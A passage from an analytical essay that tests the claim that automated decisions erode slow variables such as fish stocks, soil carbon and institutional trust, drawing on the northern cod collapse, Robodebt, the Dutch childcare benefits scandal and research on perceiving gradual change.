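| Annual growth in catching power | Change in catch rate after ten years, β = 1 | Change in catch rate after ten years, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
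| 0% | −40% | −23% |
| 2% | −27% | −6% |
| 3% | −20% | +4% |
| 5% | −2.5% | +26% |

When both effects are present, modest technical progress is enough to make a shrinking stock look healthy. The catch rate holds steady when catching power grows at roughly β times the stock's rate of decline. If β = 0.5 and the stock declines by 5 per cent a year, catching power has to grow by about 2.6 per cent a year to keep the catch rate steady.

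Fisheries scientists know about both effects and try to correct for them. They send out survey vessels that use the same gear and the same sampling plan every year, and they adjust commercial catch rates for improvements in the boats. Small errors in these adjustments add up. If scientists overlook a 2 per cent annual increase in the boats' ability to catch fish, then after 20 years they will think the stock is almost 50 per cent larger than it is.

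Better catching power can also deplete the stock faster, whereas fertiliser mostly hides a loss that has other causes. If a rule limits the number of days at sea and catching power grows by 3 per cent a year, then after ten years each day removes about a third more of the available fish. If the rule instead limits the tonnes landed, boats reach the limit sooner and stop fishing, so the same equipment can be nearly harmless to the stock.

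### The northern cod

The collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador is well documented. Foreign trawlers depleted the stock in the 1960s and early 1970s. Canada extended its control over fishing to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and its own fleet then grew with government support. During the 1980s, government scientists estimated the stock partly from the catch rates of offshore trawlers. These rates remained high, so the scientists greatly overestimated the number of cod.

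The remaining cod had gathered in dense shoals, where trawlers could still find them. Inshore fishers, who used traps and other fixed gear, complained of poor catches years before the collapse. Because their less efficient gear could not follow the fish, their catches may have reflected the size of the stock more accurately. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, putting tens of thousands of people out of work, and three decades later the stock was still far below its former size.

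Overfishing may not have been the only cause of the cod collapse, and researchers still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed. But the misleading catch rates delayed the response, as the claim's third premise would predict. The collapse is not evidence for the second premise, because people made the decisions, without any automated decision loops. Skippers chose where to fish, officials set the quotas, and subsidies and the price of cod gave the industry reasons to keep fishing.

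### What buoys and catch forecasts add

Modern tuna fleets rely much more on remote sensing. Tuna gather under floating objects, so crews set rafts adrift and return later to net the fish beneath them. Many rafts carry a buoy with an echo sounder, which estimates how much fish is below and sends the result to the boat by satellite. Companies also sell machine-learning forecasts of good fishing grounds, based on past catches and ocean conditions.

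A simple model shows how tools like these could cause hyperstability. Suppose a boat needs three days to find a shoal and one day to net it and store the catch, so it takes one shoal every four days. If the stock halves and searching takes twice as long, the boat takes one every seven days, and its catch rate drops by 43 per cent. Now suppose buoys cut search time by 90 per cent. The boat takes a shoal every 1.3 days while the stock is intact and every 1.6 days once it has halved, a drop of only 19 per cent. Because the crew spends less of its time searching, scarcity affects its catch rate less and is harder to notice. If the fleet adopts buoys during the same years in which the stock halves, its catch rate rises to 2.5 times its original level.

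Judging by the model, new software may also add less to the catch rate than the equipment that came before it. With buoys in use, searching takes 0.3 days per shoal. A forecast that halved this time would raise the catch rate by 13 per cent, whereas the buoys tripled it. Forecasts would raise the catch rate more in a fishery where crews still spend most of their time searching.

In most fleets, the forecasts are also advice. Skippers decide whether to follow them and when to set the net, so the loop is not automated in the sense used here. It would be closer to automated if companies used software to route their boats and skippers had no practical way to refuse. Even then, the harm would come from how many fish the fleet removed and how much the catch rate obscured the decline in the stock, not from the software's speed.

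Galaz and colleagues point out that AI systems trained on past ecological conditions are likely to fail when an ecosystem shifts, sometimes without warning. A catch forecast trained on years of plentiful fish might keep directing boats to the last dense shoals and perform well until those were gone. Schön and colleagues imagine people gradually forgetting what they knew about local fish stocks and quotas as they come to rely on AI, but they offer this as an illustration, without evidence from a fishery.

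No study appears to isolate the effect of automated decisions on any wild fish stock. Such a study would have to compare similar boats with and without the software while accounting for sonar, buoys, fuel prices, subsidies and quotas, all of which also affect the catch. It would also need a measure of the stock that does not depend on catch rates.

Thousands of buoys drifting across an ocean carry echo sounders that record fish whether or not a boat comes to catch them, and scientists have begun to use these records to estimate how abundant tuna are. The estimates need careful correction because the buoys are attached to rafts that attract fish. Access to data is another obstacle. A biodiversity-data expert told Schön and colleagues that fisheries data are commercially valuable, and that countries and fishers worried about EU quotas are reluctant to make them public.

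## Institutional trust as a slow variable

Scientists can sample soil and fish directly, but they have to infer trust from what people say or do. The Australian Public Service Commission's *What drives trust and satisfaction in Australian public services?* uses a 1998 definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects another party to have good intentions or behave well. **Institutional trust** is this willingness towards an organisation, such as a court, a benefits agency or a government. For example, parents show institutional trust when they spend a childcare benefit before officials have settled the final amount, because the agency could later demand the money back.

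Australia's official survey asks people whether they agree with the statement "I can trust Australian public services". According to APS Reform, the government's site on public service reform, anyone who at least "somewhat" agrees counts as trusting. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024 2025* (2025) explains that about 1,000 people have taken part each month since July 2021. A monthly figure therefore has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The commission's *Trust in Australian public services Annual Report 2025* (2025) put trust at 62 per cent and distrust at 12 per cent. Trust differs from satisfaction, since 28 per cent of people who distrusted services were still satisfied with them.

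Measured trust also depends on whom the question is about. Only 46 per cent of Australians trusted the federal government in 2023, according to an OECD survey that the same report cites. People asked about "the government" may be judging the current ministers, who could be replaced at the next election.

Only repeated surveys can establish a trend in trust, because people remember their own past trust badly. In *Political Trust in Crisis?*, van der Meer (2026) compared what people recalled with what had happened. About three quarters believed their own political trust had declined, and most overestimated the decline whatever the real trend was.

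### Does trust fit the definition?

To count as a slow variable, trust would have to change slowly and set the conditions for faster processes such as compliance. Biggs (2012) lists managing slow variables among seven principles for keeping ecosystems useful to people. Resilience researchers also count laws, values and traditions as slow variables, because these usually change over decades and shape quicker choices, such as how farmers work their land.

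Institutional trust is plausibly a slow variable too. A tax office can't audit everyone, so it relies on most people to report their income honestly. Distrust might also sustain itself, much as feedbacks can keep an ecosystem in poor condition (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Principle 3 Manage slow variables and feedbacks*, 2016). When an agency expects fraud, it checks people more strictly. Honest claimants resent this and stop cooperating, and their silence then looks like fraud to the agency.

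The evidence that trust governs compliance is less clear. Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025), the Dutch benefits agency's annual survey, gives recipients' average trust as 3.6 on a five-point scale. Their commitment to the benefit rules scored 4.41, and the acceptability of knowingly breaking them only 1.56. People can apparently have only moderate trust in an agency and still think they should obey it, although they may not admit otherwise in a survey the agency commissioned.

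General trust may be a poor guide to whether people will cooperate on a particular matter. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists. In an earlier survey, however, a third of people in France disagreed that vaccines are safe.

The bigger problem with calling institutional trust a slow variable is that, unlike topsoil, it can change sharply within months. The Canberra Times' *Government's trust deficit could bite reform* reports that confidence in the Australian government fell by 10.9 percentage points between October and January, during the bushfires of 2019–20. The New Daily's *Poll captures public's shifts in attitude towards government* (2023) reports that confidence rose from 35.6 per cent in Scott Morrison's last month as prime minister to just over 51 per cent in January 2023, eight months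 later, under a new government.

These figures measure confidence in whoever holds office, and trust in the underlying institutions may be steadier. Some people also lose trust gradually. NL Times' *Dutch gov't must pay attention to skeptical citizens* (2023) reports that SCP, the Dutch government's social research institute, studied people sceptical of the government's Covid policies and concluded that they had lost trust over several experiences of feeling ignored. But a general claim that trust changes slowly is hard to defend, and a more modest claim is that trust is slow to rebuild.

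### The asymmetry argument

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. When people rated how news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust, bad news had a much greater effect than good news. Slovic suggested that this is partly because an accident is a definite event, while years of safe operation are hardly noticeable. He added that people tend to find sources of bad news more credible, and that those who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds.

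Later tests support the asymmetry but suggest that it depends on what people already believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, and examined whether existing opinions could explain it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply that both people's initial trust and the type of news mattered. Someone who already trusts an institution may discount a bad report about it, which would make established trust more durable than Slovic's argument implies.

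A simple model shows why the asymmetry matters for systems that make many decisions. Suppose each good contact with an agency raises a person's trust by one unit and each bad contact lowers it by k units. If a share p of contacts is bad, trust declines on average when

p·k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

Trust declines once more than one contact in six is bad if k = 5, or more than one in 21 if k = 20. An agency could therefore treat most people correctly and still see trust decline.

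The model also shows that the asymmetry alone doesn't make recovery slow, because recovery time depends on how often people deal with the agency. If one bad contact cancels five good ones, someone who deals with the agency every week could recover in five weeks, while someone who deals with it once a year would need five years. Someone who avoids it altogether would never recover. Slovic's experiment measured how much events affect trust, not how long people take to recover from them, so it supports slow rebuilding only where good experiences are rare.

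### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian programme popularly known as Robodebt recovered supposed overpayments of welfare. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight. The system took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from their reports as a possible debt.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the earnings across the whole year, at A$1,000 per fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates an overpayment of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

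Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes "little to no human oversight", so Robodebt came close to an automated loop in the sense used here.

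Estimates of how many people Robodebt affected vary. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, gives about 433,000 people and A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives more than 440,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but that figure comes from the party that had opposed the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt had caused at least three suicides.

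The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it until November 2019. A settlement in 2020 provided for refunds, and another in September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion.

Speed was only one of three causes of the harm. Income averaging produced false debts at any speed, but automation greatly increased their number. By widely reported figures, the department went from about 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 a week. At the old rate, officials could have checked at most about 80,000 cases in four years, less than a fifth of the number of people the scheme affected.

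The third cause was that officials and ministers disregarded the complaints. According to The Independent, the inquiry revealed that officials pressed ahead despite knowing the scheme was unlawful. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* quotes its finding that public servants engaged in "behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman". There was no reaction gap, since the government could have stopped the scheme at any point during about three years of public criticism. A slower scheme might have lasted longer, because fewer people would have complained.

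*Accountability and justice* states that the programme undermined people's willingness to trust and engage with government services. This is probably true of the 433,000 people it pursued, but the survey data cannot confirm it. The official survey has no figures from before 2015, and those people are about 2 per cent of Australian adults. If all of them had switched from trust to distrust, the monthly figure would have fallen by about two points, less than its margin of error.

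Other events had larger effects on trust. The end of the scheme coincided with the bushfires. The polling company Roy Morgan found that distrust of government had exceeded trust since early 2019, and that trust rose early in the pandemic but fell again in 2021 after allegations of sexual assault in Parliament House. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results* (2025) reports that trust in public services has since increased.

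Ratings of individual agencies are slightly more informative. HR Career's *Trust rises post-COVID* reports that trust was lowest in Centrelink, which paid the benefits, at 63 per cent, and highest in the tax office, at 81 per cent. Robodebt may have contributed to Centrelink's low rating, but the tax office was also involved, since it supplied the income data. *Trust in Australian public services* (2024) also lists the disability insurance scheme, which had no part in Robodebt, as one of the two least trusted services. People in vulnerable situations generally need more reason to trust a service, so Centrelink might rank low even without Robodebt.

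### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and officials recalculate it later. SEO Economisch Onderzoek, a research institute, considers repayment problems inherent in this arrangement. From 2013, the tax authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, with nationality among the indicators. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications and made the decisions. Only the selection was automated, so this is a weaker example of an automated loop than Robodebt.

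Much of the financial harm came from how officials and judges interpreted the law. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Slowing down or removing the model would not have changed that rule, but the model could still affect who faced it by sending some groups' applications for review more often.

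*Politieke reactie op toeslagenaffaire* (Kester, 2021) refers to thousands of wrongly labelled parents, a count that later rose to tens of thousands. As with Robodebt, the long delay came after the warnings. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but the cabinet resigned over the scandal only in January 2021, and compensation took years more.

Dienst Toeslagen's survey gives a rare series of figures from before and after the scandal. Recipients and intermediaries, such as childcare centres and landlords, rate the agency's general performance from 1 to 10.

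| Year | Benefit recipients | Intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.10 | 5.92 |
| 2019 | 6.64 | 6.80 |
| 2020 | 6.50 | 6.41 |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 6.51 |
| 2023 | 6.05 | 6.55 |
| 2024 | 6.74 | 7.09 |
| 2025 | 6.93 | 7.05 |

Recipients' ratings rose from 2015 to 2019, while officials were still wrongly demanding money from parents. The ratings fell as the scandal became national news, stayed low until 2023, and were above their earlier level a year later. They seem to have fallen quickly and recovered fairly quickly, but the recovery is uncertain because the survey's wording changed just as the ratings jumped. The survey called the agency "Belastingdienst-Toeslagen" until 2023 and then dropped the tax authority's name.

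The ratings also measure performance, a rough proxy for trust, and leave out parents who no longer claim benefits. Childcare benefit makes up only a quarter of the recipients' average in the 2025 survey. Like the trawlers' catch rates for cod, this average can look healthy because it is measured where things are still going well.

National polls provide little further evidence. SCP's *Burgerperspectieven 2020-4* (2020) found that political trust had fallen by late 2020 but was still higher than before the pandemic. On 14 January 2021, the day before the cabinet resigned, 51 per cent of Kester's respondents still had a lot or a fair amount of trust in it. Snel, Engbersen and colleagues list the scandal, immigration and damage from gas extraction among the reasons for the decline during the pandemic. By September 2024, over half of the Dutch lacked much confidence in the government, according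 to NL Times' *Over half of Dutch don't have much confidence in government* (2024), but a different cabinet was in office by then.

Two findings suggest that rebuilding trust requires concrete remedies. EenVandaag, a Dutch news programme, polled 25,000 of its panel members after the resignation and found that 64 per cent had little confidence in the promised remedies, which included a new benefits system. Many wrote that they would believe it when they saw it. *In contact of uit beeld (2026)* found that people supported protest less when the government at least partly compensated those it had harmed, but that acknowledging the harm made no difference. Imagining harm to oneself had the strongest effect on willingness to protest, and media stories had almost none. If trust works the same way, the number of people a faulty system reaches matters more than the publicity, so automation could do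 more damage than a slow office by reaching more people.

### A model of slow erosion

Sobkowicz's September 2026 paper on the social position of science comes closest to treating trust as a slow variable in the mathematical sense. It treats public trust as a stock that the surrounding society holds, alongside researchers' capacity to make discoveries, their capacity to verify results, and the supply of talented people.

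One part of the model comes from engineering. Damage ω runs from 0 for an intact structure to 1 for a broken one and grows under a load σ:

dω/dt = C·[σ/(1 − ω)]^ν

The constants C and ν describe the material. As damage accumulates, the undamaged part of the structure carries more of the load, so damage speeds up. With ν = 3 and a constant load, the structure is only 16 per cent damaged halfway through its life and 44 per cent damaged nine tenths of the way through. The other part uses the two-speed equations from ecology, in which a slow change eventually removes a healthy state.

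Sobkowicz has not calibrated either part to data. The ecological equations are in general form, without specific functions for trust or anything else, and the rating of trust as slow to repair is Sobkowicz's own estimate. Damage in the engineering equation never heals, so applying it to trust would assume that lost trust never recovers, which is in dispute. Sobkowicz presents the models as sources of hypotheses and leaves open whether science is approaching a collapse. Automated decisions play little part in the paper, although it suggests that AI chatbots might reduce people's reliance on experts, with an uncertain net effect on trust.

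### How far the comparison with soil and fish holds

Trust is more like a fish stock than like soil, because it can fall quickly and may still rebuild slowly, as the northern cod did. But the cod's slow recovery is documented, whereas confidence in the Australian government rose by about 15 points in eight months. The comparison fits best for people who avoid an institution after a bad experience, and worst for the public's opinion of whoever is in office.

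The reasoning about averages applies well to trust, since a national survey can miss a severe loss of trust among the people whom an automated system has harmed, much as a good harvest can hide poor soil. Neither scandal provides evidence of a level of trust below which cooperation suddenly fails, so the reasoning about thresholds applies poorly. Sobkowicz points out that people may also deliberately attack trust where it is weakest, a risk that soil does not face.

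Unlike soil or fish stocks, trust can also be mistaken. An Australian who stopped believing Centrelink's debt letters in 2017 had good reason to, and restoring that trust while income averaging continued would have made the harm worse. A decline in trust is therefore a loss only when the institution still deserves to be trusted. In both scandals, the warnings came from people who had stopped trusting the agency's calculations, and officials could have used their complaints to correct the system years earlier.

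## Whether people can track slow change

The claim's third premise is that people cannot track the loss of a slow variable in time to correct it. They might fail to perceive the loss, misunderstand how it accumulates, or never measure it. Each failure has a different remedy, and better sensors directly address only the lack of measurement.

### When each generation starts from a lower normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal and judged later losses against that. Researchers now call this **shifting baseline syndrome**. If a stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year, someone with a 25-year career sees it fall by 40 per cent. After three such careers in a row, the stock has fallen by 78 per cent, although each person saw it fall by only 40 per cent.

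Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience perceived their environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 results with a clear direction. The same was true of 22 of 23 results on the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had become worse and scarcer was over 70 per cent lower in younger generations than in older ones.

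The pattern is widespread, but its size is uncertain. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance, and gave the studies an average quality score of 2 out of 5. They also suspect that fisheries researchers who found no age difference sometimes didn't publish their results.

Another problem is that many of the studies asked people how much their environment had changed. A 70-year-old fisher who reports more change than a 25-year-old may have lived through more of it, in which case both are right. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, just as most people overestimate how far their own political trust has fallen. The age gap is therefore good evidence that personal experience records slow change poorly, but weaker evidence that societies forget it, because societies can also keep written records.

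### Gradual change on a graph

People may underrate a gradual change even when they can see the whole record. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

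On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the freezing record rated it at 7.5, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Compared with people who saw the temperatures, those who saw only the freezing record also thought that temperatures had risen more.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. The researchers had built a constant rate of change into both sets of data, but 73 per cent said they saw a point of pronounced change in the freezing record, and 56 per cent said so for temperatures. People who saw one also rated the impact higher. A third experiment, with 247 people and real lake and temperature records, again produced higher ratings for the freezing data. The published version is *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

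These results give the third premise only limited support. A rating of 6.6 out of 10 does not mean that participants missed the change, and there was no correct rating to compare it with. Participants also saw eighty years of data at once, which people never do in daily life. The experiments do show that presentation matters, and that a yes-or-no display works partly by suggesting a sudden break that never happened. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model for locating such breaks tended to make the same error, so replacing human readers with software would not necessarily prevent it.

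### Misjudging how losses add up

People can read a graph of inflows and outflows correctly and still misjudge how much has accumulated. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All of the students had studied calculus. About 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. Only 44 per cent could say when the most people were inside, and 31 per cent when the fewest were.

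Finding the peak takes no arithmetic, because the store fills as long as more people enter than leave and is therefore fullest when the lines for entries and exits cross. But 29 per cent of the students chose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the **correlation heuristic**, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

In further experiments, the researchers simplified the data, replaced the graph with a table or plain text, and changed the story to one about a bathtub or two cars. None of these changes helped significantly. They also told 32 undergraduates after each attempt which answers were wrong, and let them leave as soon as all their answers were right. These students needed 4.6 attempts on average, and some had not succeeded after an hour.

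*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* objects that coordinate graphs may have hidden what participants understood. The plain-text version is evidence against this, since fewer than half of those who read it answered either question about the stock correctly. But that version listed 24 numbers in sentences, which is not a very natural format either. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure with 400 participants and identified several variables that influence how people answer, so the exact percentages probably depend on the test.

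This mistake matters for depleted stores such as aquifers. Suppose that an aquifer gains 40 units of water a year and farmers pump 50. If they cut pumping to 45, someone using the correlation heuristic would expect the aquifer to start recovering, but it would keep losing water, at half the previous rate. A government could truthfully announce a reduction in pumping every year for several years while the water table kept dropping.

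*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1998 paper by Erling Moxnes, reports an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, managed a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Each person had exclusive rights to the stock, so nobody had competitors. They still built fleets 60 per cent too large on average, and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Moxnes attributes this to misperception of feedback.

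The owner of a new fishery can overestimate its sustainable catch because early catches are high. In an invented example, an unfished stock of 1,000 tonnes follows the standard logistic growth curve and can sustain a catch of at most 100 tonnes a year, once fishing has reduced it to 500 tonnes. If the owner takes five years to reduce it at a steady pace, the catch averages about 167 tonnes a year, because it includes 500 tonnes of the original stock as well as new growth. A fleet built for that catch will be two thirds too large from then on.

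Moxnes's result is stronger evidence for the third premise than the department store task, because the participants knew the industry and had good reason to look after the stock. But the fishery was simulated, and a stock 15 per cent below its best level is far from collapse. Real fisheries also employ scientists who calculate how a stock responds to catches. Poor intuition about accumulation is therefore more likely to affect which boats people buy and which catch limits they accept than to affect the official estimate of how many fish are left.

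### How long measurement takes

Soil carbon is hard to monitor because it varies more from one spot in a field to the next than it changes in a year. *Soil organic carbon assessment in perennial agriculture* calculates the smallest detectable change at a site in Alnarp, Sweden, as

MDD = (σ/√n)·(t₁ + t₂)

Here σ is the variation between samples, n is the number of samples, and t₁ and t₂ are statistical factors that limit false alarms and missed changes. The smallest detectable change in the top 30 centimetres is 1,530 grams of carbon per square metre with ten samples and about 450 grams with 93. Dividing the smallest detectable change by the annual change gives the waiting time. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures.

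| Change in soil carbon, grams per square metre a year | Years to detect it with 10 samples | Years to detect it with 93 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 15 |
| 100 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.9 |

The study was about gains in carbon, but the same formula applies to losses. The formula assumes the starting value is known. If researchers also had to estimate that value from ten separate samples, each wait in the middle column would be about a third longer.

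Satellites cover far more land than field sampling but do not necessarily detect change sooner. *Spatiotemporal Monitoring of Cropland Soil Organic Carbon Changes From Space* found that it took at least 25 years of observations for the measured change in soil carbon to exceed the model's uncertainty. It could not confirm changes in one set of fields that researchers resampled after ten years. It also cites experiments in which field sampling took up to 15 years to detect a significant change in soils that receive little carbon. Satellite archives already cover several decades, however, so the observation period need not start now.

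Fish stocks change faster, and scientists assess the important ones much more often. In the usual European cycle, they assess a stock using data through the end of the previous year, and governments use the result to set the catch limit for the next year. The data are therefore a year old when the limit takes effect and two years old when it expires. Scientists assess other stocks only every few years or not at all.

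Whether such delays are too long depends on how much time is left. At the average Midwest erosion rate, a field would take about a century to lose 20 centimetres of topsoil, so people could spend 25 years confirming a trend and still have decades to respond. A two-year delay could be worse for a fish stock that a fleet can deplete in five years. The third premise is therefore not necessarily strongest for the slowest variables.

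People also tend to measure the wrong quantity. Rocha and colleagues point out that lake researchers often have data on nutrient concentrations in the water but not on nutrient loading, the slower pressure that pushes a lake towards a shift. Decades of concentration data could still miss phosphorus building up on farms.

### What sensors and AI can add

The technology that makes fast decisions can also help people track slow variables. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) reviews uses of AI in environmental research, using an AI-supported survey of more than 8,500 publications. Machine learning can pick out schools of fish in echo-sounder recordings, follow changes in vegetation in satellite images, and detect rare species from traces of DNA in seawater. People used to do much of this work by examining samples or images one at a time, which limited how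 often and how widely they could monitor.

Google DeepMind paid for the project's workshop and research assistance and employs two of the contributors, so the report's optimism about AI deserves some caution. But the report also notes that satellite data cover only a few decades, which is short compared with slow processes in soils, oceans and ice sheets. Software can extract more information from the existing record but cannot extend it.

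A rough calculation for the Swedish site shows how much automated sampling might help. Suppose that soil carbon falls at a steady rate b, that m samples a year each have a random error σ, and that someone fits a straight line to the results. The time needed to detect the decline is about

T = (12·z²·σ² / (m·b²))^(1/3)

where z is about 3.2 for the same limits on false alarms and missed changes as before. With a loss of 30 grams per square metre a year and ten samples a year, T is about 29 years. With 1,000 samples a year, it is about six. A hundred times as many samples thus shortens the wait by a factor of less than five, because of the cube root.

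Six years instead of 29 would be a great improvement, and it is the best reason to doubt the third premise. But the six-year figure holds only if the errors are independent. If a wet year shifts every reading in the same direction, taking more readings that year does not help. Someone also has to pay for the samples, and a farmer who earns nothing from knowing the soil's carbon content has little reason to.

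### Warning signs before a threshold

A variable's average level may barely change before a regime shift, so researchers also look for **early-warning signals**, which are changes in how a system fluctuates. The best known is **critical slowing down**, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold.

Near a resting point, a disturbance x shrinks at some rate k while random events such as storms keep adding new ones:

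dx/dt = −kx + noise of strength σ

The variance of x is then σ²/(2k), and the correlation between readings taken a time τ apart is e^(−kτ). As k falls towards zero, the fluctuations grow and successive readings become more strongly correlated. The table gives these quantities for the imaginary lake from the first section, with time in years.

| Recycling r (slow) | Turbidity | Recovery rate k | Correlation between readings a year apart | Variance, compared with first row |
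|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| 1.46 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.96 | about 23 |

The row for 1.46 marks the deadline, after which cutting the farms' phosphorus can no longer undo a flip. By then turbidity has risen by only 5 per cent while the recovery rate has fallen by 42 per cent, so in principle the recovery rate is a much better signal.

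In practice, the change in a lake's recovery rate, k, is hard to estimate. If recycling rises by 0.04 a year, the deadline is 24 years away. The true recovery rate averages about 0.81 over the first 12 years and 0.64 over the last 12, a difference of 0.17. But an estimate of k from T years of data has a standard error of about √(2k/T), even with a perfect sensor running continuously, because a lake that takes about a year to recover gives few examples of recovery in 12 years. The standard error of the difference is about 0.49, almost three times the 0.17 difference.

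An alarm that went off wrongly for 5 per cent of stable lakes would catch about 7 per cent of the lakes that were deteriorating in this way, barely better than chance. If the lakes recovered in about a week instead of a year, the same alarm would catch roughly three quarters. Even then, if only one lake in 50 was deteriorating, about three out of four alarms would be false. Variance can also rise for reasons unrelated to deterioration. If storm disturbances became 31 per cent stronger, they would raise it as much as the lake's entire approach to the deadline.

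Results from real ecosystems have been discouraging so far. Rocha and colleagues report that common early-warning indicators predict forest die-off poorly. Researchers have also used these indicators to map where ecosystems are losing resilience, but the maps depend on the method and data used and sometimes contradict each other. None of the mapping papers that Rocha and colleagues discuss includes an attempt to assess its own errors. Theoretical work also suggests that regime shifts in connected systems may occur without warning signals.

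Measuring the rate of false alarms requires data on systems that did not shift, and Rocha and colleagues note that researchers have documented few of these. A signal that seems to have preceded every known collapse could be just as common in ecosystems that never collapsed.

Machine learning has not solved this problem. According to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, programs can detect tipping points in simulated data, but researchers have rarely tested them on real data. The simulations usually assume that a tipping point exists and that only a few variables matter, which may not be true of a real forest or lake. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues call recent attempts to predict observed abrupt changes promising, but say there are too few labelled records from real systems to train and evaluate such programs properly.

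### Whether software tracks slow variables better than people

Records in a database remain available after the people who collected them retire, so a program can compare today's fish stock with that of 1970 as easily as with last year's. A program that tracks pumping and rainfall can also add up the difference over time without using the correlation heuristic. Automation is therefore more likely to remedy these two failures than to cause them.

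A program's advantage over people in tracking slow change shrinks when its data cover too short a period or measure the wrong thing. If a program learns from a fixed number of recent records, those records cover less time as its time steps get shorter, and they can leave out the distant past. In a fishery, a program that receives only catch rates is as likely as a skipper to be misled by hyperstability, in which catch rates stay high while the fish population declines.

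*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* reports that AI weather models perform surprisingly well in climates warmer than those in their training data, but that their forecasts for these climates are biased towards the cold. This resembles a shifting baseline in reverse, because old data skews the estimate towards conditions that no longer exist.

GovSim, a simulation released in 2024, tests whether AI agents can look after a shared resource. In one scenario, five language-model agents fished a lake whose stock could double every month, up to a limit. Across several kinds of resource, the best model of the time avoided collapse in only about half of its runs. Those models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

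GovSim also tests restraint and cooperation more than tracking, because the simulation told the agents how many fish were left. An agent that cooperated perfectly in GovSim could still fail to track a stock whose size it had to estimate. To test tracking, researchers would have to withhold the stock's size, give the agents only catch data and occasional noisy surveys, and let the stock decline over simulated decades.

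Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to set catches in simulated fisheries. As with a simulated aquifer, training in the simulation helps only if the equations are right. If the researchers left out colder water or the boats' growing ability to find fish, the program could not learn about either. Success in a simulation is evidence that a program can find a good harvest rule for a known system, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a change in the real one.

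### Knowing that something is declining and being able to act

People who track a loss can correct it only if they also have the power to change what is happening and a reason to use that power. Moxnes's participants had both, since they owned the whole stock and gained nothing from ruining it. They failed because they did not understand what was happening to the stock, so better information or training might have helped them.

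Newfoundland's inshore fishers had a different problem. They noticed the cod declining, but the government set the quotas. Rocha and colleagues describe one form of power as an imbalance in which one group's decisions affect another group more than the reverse, as when upstream farmers take water that downstream farmers need. A good gauge would let the downstream farmers measure exactly how much water they were losing, but it would not get them more water.

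People can know about a slow change and have the power to act on it, yet lack a motive to do so. Estimates for the Georges Bank cod fishery, off New England, suggest that the industry had strong financial reasons to lobby for looser catch limits even when fishers had little confidence in their own view of the stock. A collapse would eventually have hurt them too, but impatient owners give little weight to distant losses.

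Automated monitoring may do nothing to solve these problems, because the people who own the sensors often profit from the extraction. A farming company whose instruments record a falling water table will know years before its neighbours do, and may respond by drilling a deeper well.

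## Whether this is a distinct way of losing human control

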